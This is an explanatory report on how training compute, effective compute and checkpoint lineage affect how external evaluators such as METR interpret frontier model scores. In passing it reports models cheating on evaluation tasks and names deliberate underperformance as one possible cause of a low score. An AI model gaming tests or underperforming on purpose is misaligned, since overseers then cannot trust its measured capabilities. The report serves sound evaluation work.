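# Training compute and checkpoint history in frontier model evaluations

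## What a test score leaves out about how a model was trained

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Around the release of each one, people inside and outside the company that trained it test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping to build weapons, breaking into computer systems or carrying out AI research with little human direction. These tests usually produce a score, but how to interpret it depends partly on things the test does not measure: how much computation the company used to train the model, which earlier models it was developed from, and how much training is still to come. Testers outside the company often know little about these things.

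A test from November 2025 illustrates the difficulty. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own, spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI was about to release. METR's main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Codex-Max it came to 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, stood at 2 hours 17 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which easily takes in the old one. (The comparison is somewhat better than that sounds, since much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and so pushes both models' figures the same way.)

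An improvement of twenty-five minutes could have several explanations. OpenAI may have given an existing model a little extra training, which would be expected to produce a small gain. It may instead have trained a much stronger model with far more computation, and METR's set-up failed at "elicitation", the evaluators' term for bringing out what a model can do. Or METR may have tested an unfinished model that was due more training. The small gain is reassuring only if the first explanation is right.

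METR was able to investigate elicitation on its own. The model did worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step), and its time horizon was below an hour. Letting the model write more than 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt helped only modestly. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted as successes the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still thought far from concerning.

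Such checking cannot reveal how large the training run was. METR depended on OpenAI for that, and OpenAI said the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in effective training compute, which is roughly the computation spent, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI also gave METR two successive versions of the model and, four days after handing over the second, said it was the final one. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements about the model and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

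### How METR and Epoch AI arrive at a score

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They first pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

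Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also reads an 80% horizon off the curve, which for Codex-Max was about 30 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine β and the rest of the curve, which predicts that the model succeeds on eight-hour tasks a little under 30% of the time.

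METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure also applies to only one kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

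That note gives the usual error as a factor of about two in each direction, and METR adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Codex-Max was 18% above GPT-5. The error is large partly because few long tasks have reliable human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks that same month, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in horizon also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier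 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The other score that recurs in this field is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Any single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and different models have taken different benchmarks, so raw scores do not line up across years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, provides the method for joining them. Epoch AI likens the result to chess ratings, with benchmarks in the role of rated puzzles. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

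expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the table of known results. A steep slope means that a benchmark separates models sharply over a narrow range. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a rise from 140 to 150 on the index should take a model from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses only benchmark results, with no assumption about compute or release date, so an evaluator can plot the index against either without circular reasoning.

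Small gains are also hard to detect with the index. In Epoch AI's figures to December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 150.25, with a 90% interval from 148.79 to 152.00, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, Codex-Max's 18% gain would equal about 1.2 points, well below the roughly 3.2-point width of GPT-5.1's interval. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, built mostly on its own benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

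Both measures were at least usable in late 2025. By June 2026, METR's time horizon for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust and relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Evaluators have to rely more on what is known about a model's training when its score is less precise.

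### How one training run yields many models

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer sets up a network with billions of numerical weights, or many more, and gives them random values. It then runs a huge body of text through the network, which predicts the next token at each point. An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

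Everything after pretraining is post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats the pretraining procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, another model or a person. Post-training used to be a small part of training, but for many models it no longer is. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing only suggests a link, but it is a reason not to judge a model's training by the size of the pretraining run alone.

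Throughout training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (some developers say "snapshots"). Checkpoints let engineers resume after a hardware failure and follow progress, but each is also a working model that somebody can test, release or train further in a new direction, so one pretraining run can lead to many different models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model. For one test in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Even identical weights can produce different scores, because a model often does better when it is allowed to reason longer before answering. Epoch AI's list therefore has entries such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)".

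A model's lineage is the chain of base models, checkpoints and later training that produced it. Its training schedule sets out the stages of the run, their length and compute, and what remains to be done. Product names are a poor guide to either. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 an upgrade to Opus 5, but "upgrade" could mean a new pretraining run or a few more weeks of reinforcement learning on an old base.

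### What an external evaluator gets to see

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. They include METR, which takes no payment for the work; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most of this testing needs the developer's cooperation, since nobody else has the model before release. Of the fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

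Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. METR's test is a typical example of outside evaluation. METR (2026) used five tasks and had ten business days of access through an API, which let it send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. In this arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and training records. Ten days is also a short time, since a full time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks. It has to get access working, choose a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, launch about a thousand runs, restart the ones that break, and have several people review suspected cheating.

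Evaluators learn about training mostly by asking the developer. METR sends developers an assurance checklist of statements to confirm about the model and its training. OpenAI's answers for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

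Not all of this is made public. METR tested Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. From METR's later and much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

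The public usually sees the results in a system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model, the tests it ran and its judgement of the risks. METR's summaries for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 appeared in Anthropic's system cards. METR drafted the summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text.

### Which question each piece of information helps to answer

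Whether a result is on trend depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. If OpenAI had used 10% more compute for Codex-Max than for GPT-5, an 18% longer time horizon would not be surprising. If it had used ten times as much, the same score would look suspiciously low, and METR would have had good reason to suspect poor elicitation, a fault in the model or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's one sentence about effective compute was therefore important to the assessment, and it is a concern that METR could not check it. Dates are a weaker substitute for compute. METR (2026) could not find an upper limit to the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, with a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic in support.

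A model's training history affects whether findings about earlier models still apply to it. No evaluator repeats every test on every version, so evaluators carry some conclusions over from earlier models. METR based its verdict on Codex-Max partly on its longer study of GPT-5 and on the belief that nothing critical had changed in the model's architecture or training incentives. Anthropic argued similarly in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new concerning properties. The strength of such an argument depends on how much the two models share, which outsiders may have to guess. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) inferred from matching dates alone that two unnamed Anthropic models on a METR chart were checkpoints of the same pretrained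 models as public releases. METR later identified one of the two, "Model 3 Early", as the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that it had tested in September.

An evaluator needs the training schedule to predict what further training will add. In its report on Codex-Max, METR forecast that OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for the next six months, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no particularly large increase in compute. OpenAI would know about a planned increase, and METR wrote that it hoped to base future forecasts on developers' plans. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint also needs to know whether two days or two months of reinforcement learning remain.

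Compute thresholds are amounts, or increases, of training compute at which a law or a company's own policy requires testing, notification or safeguards. An evaluator can't tell from a capability score whether a model has crossed one, since a well-designed small run can outscore a wasteful large one. The evaluator needs the FLOP count and, where a rule covers a model's whole history, the lineage as well, because the compute used to train an old base model counts towards the total for its descendants.

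## How training compute and effective compute are calculated

A developer can count the operations in a training run from the design of the model or from the chips that did the work. Counting from the design takes two numbers and a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each token), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming value by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards from the prediction error, which takes four more: a multiplication and an addition to carry the error back to the previous layer, and another pair to calculate how the weight should change. Updating the weight adds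 almost nothing to the total because it happens only once per batch of perhaps several million tokens.

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule counts only "active" parameters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters but use only 200 billion of them on any one token, so using the total would overstate the compute tenfold. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. This makes little difference for short texts, but the compute needed for attention grows with length and can become substantial for very long ones.

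The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 35 days (about 3 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is again 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation is the least certain input, because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for engineers to fix failures. Assuming 30% instead of 40% lowers the total by a quarter.

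Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute can differ even when both are done correctly. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the chips do 8 operations per weight per token, but the 6ND rule counts only 6. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for AI developers, and estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That margin is about right for pretraining, but there are larger disagreements about what to include in the total.

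### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a cost that pretraining does not have, because the model has to generate its attempts before the developer can train on them. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token afterwards takes the usual 6. The same reasoning as before gives

C = 2 × N × (tokens generated) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on)

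If the model above makes 100 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers often discard many attempts before updating the weights. For example, if the model always or never succeeds at a task, there may be nothing to learn from comparing its attempts. If the developer trains on only a fifth of the tokens, the updates take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total is 3.2 × 10^24. A team that counted only the weight updates would report little more than a third of that total. The updates would make up an even smaller share of chip time, because chips usually run well below their peak when they generate text one token at a time. If a second model grades the attempts, its operations add to the total.

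In a 2025 essay on compute-based policy, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. They estimate that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute. They also estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace cannot last, since a single tenfold increase from 10% already brings reinforcement learning level with pretraining. But it does mean that the 6ND figure for a pretraining run, which once covered nearly all training compute, may now cover only half.

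### Teachers, synthetic data and abandoned runs

Other models may also have contributed to the training. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Epoch AI and DeepMind essay gives DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's compute. The 3% covers only the student's own training run, not the compute used to train the teacher or generate its outputs. Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because a model has to generate the text. For Microsoft's phi-4, the essay estimates that this took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which is unusually high.

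The table applies a series of accounting choices to the same hypothetical model. The first three rows come from the examples above, the fourth uses phi-4's share, and the last two are invented.

| What the developer counts | Adds (10^25 FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 0.12 | 2.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 0.2 | 2.72 |
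| Writing synthetic training text | 0.6 | 3.32 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 1.2 | 4.52 |
| Training the teacher model | 10 | 14.52 |

The largest total is six times the smallest, although all of them describe the same weights. The right total depends on what it is used for. There is a good case for leaving out abandoned runs when predicting what a model can do, since none of their weights survive in the final model, but they should be included when judging how much a company spent to develop it. Whether to include the teacher's compute is harder to decide. Much of the student's ability comes from the teacher, but a developer that distils ten students from one teacher would then count the same run ten times.

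Published advice differs on which compute to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting the large pretraining run, because this fits the known relationships between compute and performance and avoids remeasuring after each round of fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the compute that goes into a project, except for pre-existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society, and would require an itemised account. Epoch AI's estimates include pretraining and post-training but leave out synthetic data. Laws have their own lists of what to count, and the EU's includes synthetic data.

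The main objection in the Epoch AI and DeepMind essay is that even a complete compute count adds together different kinds of training, although a FLOP of reasoning training can currently raise capability far more than a FLOP of further pretraining. From GPT-4o to o1, for example, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, for a small amount of extra compute. In the essay's view, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Some of the gain comes from compute used during the test, because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, and this makes the evidence a little weaker. The essay's claim that o1 started from GPT-4o was also a guess, but SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* has since reported that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for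 o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

The essay does not reject compute as a measure, because developers allocate it roughly in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still come from the largest budgets. That seems right for picking out models that deserve a closer look. But an evaluator judging whether a particular score is surprising needs a breakdown of the total, since an extra 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning leads to quite different expectations than the same amount of extra pretraining.

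### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

Raw compute also misses improvements in method. A developer that finds a better network design, or better training text, can reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is meant to capture both at once:

effective compute = compute multiplier × raw compute

The multiplier is the factor by which better algorithms or data have cut the compute needed for a given performance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) defines effective compute in a footnote as the computation that "some fixed set of algorithms" would have needed to perform equally well.

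Suppose a developer trained its earlier model with 10^25 FLOP and its later one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using new methods that need only a third of the compute the old ones did. Matching the later model with the old methods would have taken 3 × (2 × 10^25) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Raw compute doubled, but with a multiplier of 3, effective compute grew sixfold.

A multiplier has no meaning without a reference method. The same developer might measure everything against its 2023 methods, with a multiplier of 5 for the earlier model and 15 for the later one. The scale-up is still sixfold, since (15 × 2) / (5 × 1) = 6. But the later model's effective compute is now 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25, so an outsider can learn very little from a figure in "effective FLOP" without knowing the reference method.

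*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) defines the reference precisely enough for forecasters to bet on. The definition is based on how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one, if it had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. It includes the three months because a method tuned for one size of run rarely works well at a much larger size without changes, and a badly tuned reference would inflate the multiplier.

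### How developers estimate a multiplier

No developer trains a frontier model twice, once with each method. It compares the methods on small models, usually by their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the developer averages this over a large sample. (Some developers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.) For any one method, loss falls in a regular way as compute grows:

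L = L0 + a × C^(−α)

The developer trains several small models with the old method at different compute budgets, then does the same with the new method. It fits the curve L = L0 + aC^(−α) to each set of results, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP and the new one needs 10^19, the multiplier is 3. The developer then assumes that the multiplier will be the same for a run a million times larger.

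Measuring effective compute takes a lot of work, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows. Patel and Han took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, repeated the runs with different random starting points, and searched for the best model size at each budget. They compared models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. At 10^19 FLOP, better data multiplied effective compute by 12.0 over the whole period, and better recipes by 3.7. The usual name for what such multipliers measure, "algorithmic progress", is somewhat misleading, since data contributed more than recipes.

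Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han compared the combined 2025 recipe and data with those of 2019, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about fifteenfold over the six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. Multiplying the gains from its individual improvements gives 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. In both cases, multiplying separately measured gains overstated the total almost threefold. A developer that multiplies the gains from a running list of its improvements could easily make this error in good faith.

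Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies' numbers are hard to compare directly because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores change with the data and with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Changes within one developer's series are easier to interpret if the developer has kept the test text and tokenizer the same or corrected for the difference.

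### How fast methods have been improving

An evaluator who learns only a model's raw compute might want to add a typical gain from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains one of the more careful attempts to measure it, which arrives at about sixfold a year. In other words, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a sixth each year. The method assumes that a model's capability score S depends on its training compute F as

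S = k × ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. (These scores are on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 has 2.65, and not on the rescaled public index.) If compute and methods improve together, as they usually do, the data cannot show which of them caused a gain. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k first, from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of leading models and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

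The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on twelve models from one company. The first Llama family alone would give a 5-fold gain a year, Llama 2 a 4-fold gain, and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues suspect that the Llama 3.1 estimate is inaccurate but found no good reason to drop it. They left out distilled models, whose own training compute is a poor guide to where their abilities came from. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate to 9.

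Earlier work had suggested slower progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated about threefold a year for pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this with other estimates, from threefold (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) to twentyfold (Scher), and most of them have ranges that span a factor of twenty or more. The 2024 estimate treats all developers as equally good at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make progress up to nine times slower. A few wasteful models can also have a large influence on estimates. One objection to *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* was that its result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any model that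 matches one of these a little later looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, a fivefold gain in a month is a gain of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 millionfold.

The Epoch AI post gives a guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and cautions that this number could easily change. The wide range matters less when an evaluator compares successive models, which are often only months apart. Over three months, a sixfold annual rate comes to a factor of 1.6, and an annual range of 1 to 50 shrinks to between 1 and 2.7. The more serious risk is that one developer has moved much faster than the industry average. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's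 loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A plot of loss against date cannot separate better methods from larger runs, but the acceleration suggests that an average from 2025 is a poor guide to a model from late 2026.

### Where a single multiplier breaks down

The sixfold scale-up in the worked example is based on the assumption that the new methods save two thirds of the compute at any size of run. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The loss curves have different slopes, so the gap widens as runs get larger. Most of the newer refinements they tested showed no such effect and together reduced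 compute by less than a factor of ten.

They then extended the curves to the scale of 2023 and estimated a total 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from these two changes yielding larger gains as compute budgets increased, rather than from a series of new inventions.

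A small difference in slope can change a multiplier substantially, and an error of 0.01 in the exponent would be easy to make. If the exponent α is 0.08 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one, setting the two losses equal shows that the multiplier grows in proportion to C^(0.09/0.08 − 1), or C^0.125. Between a test at 10^19 FLOP and a frontier run at 10^25, it rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6. A developer that measured a multiplier of 3 in its small runs would then have one of about 17 at the frontier, and the sixfold scale-up would actually be about 34-fold.

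It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend the curves several orders of magnitude beyond the models Gundlach and colleagues trained. Epoch AI's post calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for changes in the exponents, found them negligible, and left them out of their main model. Their data came from many published models that differed in many ways, so they could have missed a real effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the question as settled and calls a single multiplier misspecified. It offers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. That goes further than small experiments can support, although Gundlach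 and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence than the absence of an effect in Ho and colleagues' noisy data.

The choice of reference can matter even more when slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that uses the same modern design every year and buys more compute. The multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when the same models are measured against an ordinary transformer without a mixture of experts.

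Multipliers also depend on the task. In Patel and Han's experiment, a 2020 text collection called the Pile did worse than the smaller one from 2019, probably because it was full of scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, while the tests were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have done better on a coding test. Patel and Han expect other benchmarks would have given "very different looking numbers". An evaluator who worries about cyberattacks or laboratory biology can't assume that a multiplier from general text applies to those tasks.

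Effective compute fits reinforcement learning least well, because loss describes the base model and misses any later training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Measured by loss, the scale-up is a factor of about 1. On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the two models score 1.77 and 2.51, and dividing the difference by k = 0.168 implies a factor of about 80. With the values of k from the separate Llama families, the estimate ranges from 40 to nearly 500.

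It is unclear whether the larger figure describes anything real. It is the compute the old methods would have needed to match o3, and perhaps no amount of ordinary pretraining would have been enough. Small-scale tests help less here than in pretraining, because reasoning training does little without a capable base model. According to the Epoch AI post, it would probably have done little for a model like GPT-2. Estimates of post-training gains are therefore crude. The post lists about tenfold for the first reasoning models on two benchmarks, 5- to 30-fold for individual techniques, and an informal estimate from Anthropic of threefold a year, given without justification. METR's pilot study avoided the problem by using a definition based on how an imagined panel of experts would judge each model's economic value. That definition is sensible for a forecasting question, but nobody can use it to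 calculate a scale-up.

### What to ask about a reported figure

Two honest teams can therefore report very different figures for the same model. Suppose a developer builds two products on the same base model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. The earlier product added 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and the later one added 2.2 × 10^25. A team that counts only pretraining and compares losses reports a scale-up of 1, meaning no change. A team that counts all training finds that raw compute doubled, from 2.1 to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it also judges from benchmarks that the old methods would have needed eight times as much compute as the new ones, it reports a scale-up of 16. A big jump in test scores would alarm an evaluator who was given only the figure of 1, but might seem a little small to one who was given 16.

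When OpenAI told METR that the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were consistent with the growth in effective compute, that sentence depended on choices of this kind. To interpret such a statement, an evaluator needs answers to at least these questions:

- Which stages does the raw figure include, and how much compute went into each? Reinforcement learning needs two entries, one for generating attempts and one for updating weights.
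- Did other models supply training data or act as teachers, and does the figure include their compute?
- Which earlier model or method is the reference, and had the developer tuned it properly for the larger scale?
- What counted as equal performance: loss (on which text) or benchmark scores (on which benchmarks, and with how much thinking time)?
- At what scale did the developer measure the multiplier, and how far did it extrapolate?
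- Did it test the improvements together, or multiply separate gains?
- What range does the developer consider plausible?

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic for its calculation of the scale-up between models, not just the result. Without the calculation, the safest use of a compute figure is to compare it with earlier figures that the same developer calculated in the same way. For instance, a team that always omits synthetic data will get nearly the right ratio between two models as long as both used similar proportions of it. The comparison fails when the mix of training compute changes, as it did when OpenAI shifted from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning.

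## Placing a model on a capability trend

Evaluators usually interpret a model's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier models, plotted against either release date or training compute. Anyone can plot the trend by date, because it requires only published scores and release dates. Plotting it by compute can help explain why a model scored as it did, but for most frontier models only the developer has the compute figures.

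### What each kind of trend can show

In METR's first time-horizon data, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. An evaluator can use these rates to judge whether a new model is ahead of the trend or behind it, but not to explain why, because larger training runs, better methods and longer thinking time have all arrived together.

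Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models (which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer) and for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not tell from the dates which change was responsible. The fourth measure, built from results on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

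A compute trend relates the score to what the developer put in. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models, for example, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For frontier models, Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168 gives a rough exchange rate. Converted to the public ECI scale with the scores of GPT-4o and o3, it comes to about 5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. (The 2.7 is e, because the formula uses natural logarithms.) Epoch AI's rule of thumb equates 5 points with a doubling of the time horizon, so

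new horizon / old horizon ≈ 2^(ln S)

where S is the scale-up in effective compute. Doubling effective compute should lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, and a tenfold increase should lengthen it by a factor of 4.9. The error is large. With the values of k from the separate Llama families, doubling the horizon could take anything from 2.2 to 5.4 times as much effective compute.

Suppose a developer's last model had a time horizon of 2 hours and its new one has a horizon of 8 hours. Two doublings imply that effective compute grew about 7.4-fold. If the developer used seven times as many training operations for the new model, scale explains nearly all of the gain. If it used only 1.5 times as many, its methods must have become about five times more efficient. The difference affects what to expect from the next model, because the developer can reuse better methods and combine them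 with a larger budget, but another sevenfold increase in compute would take far more chips and money.

The same calculation can reveal a score that is too low. If effective compute had grown fiftyfold, the new model's horizon should have been about 30 hours, and a result of 8 hours would need explaining. The cause could be poor elicitation, a fault in the model or deliberate underperformance, or the developer may simply have overestimated how well its new methods would work at full scale.

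### How OpenAI's assurance supported the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR used both kinds of trend to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but could check only one. The model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month date trends, and within the 95% confidence interval of each. METR therefore called the model an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

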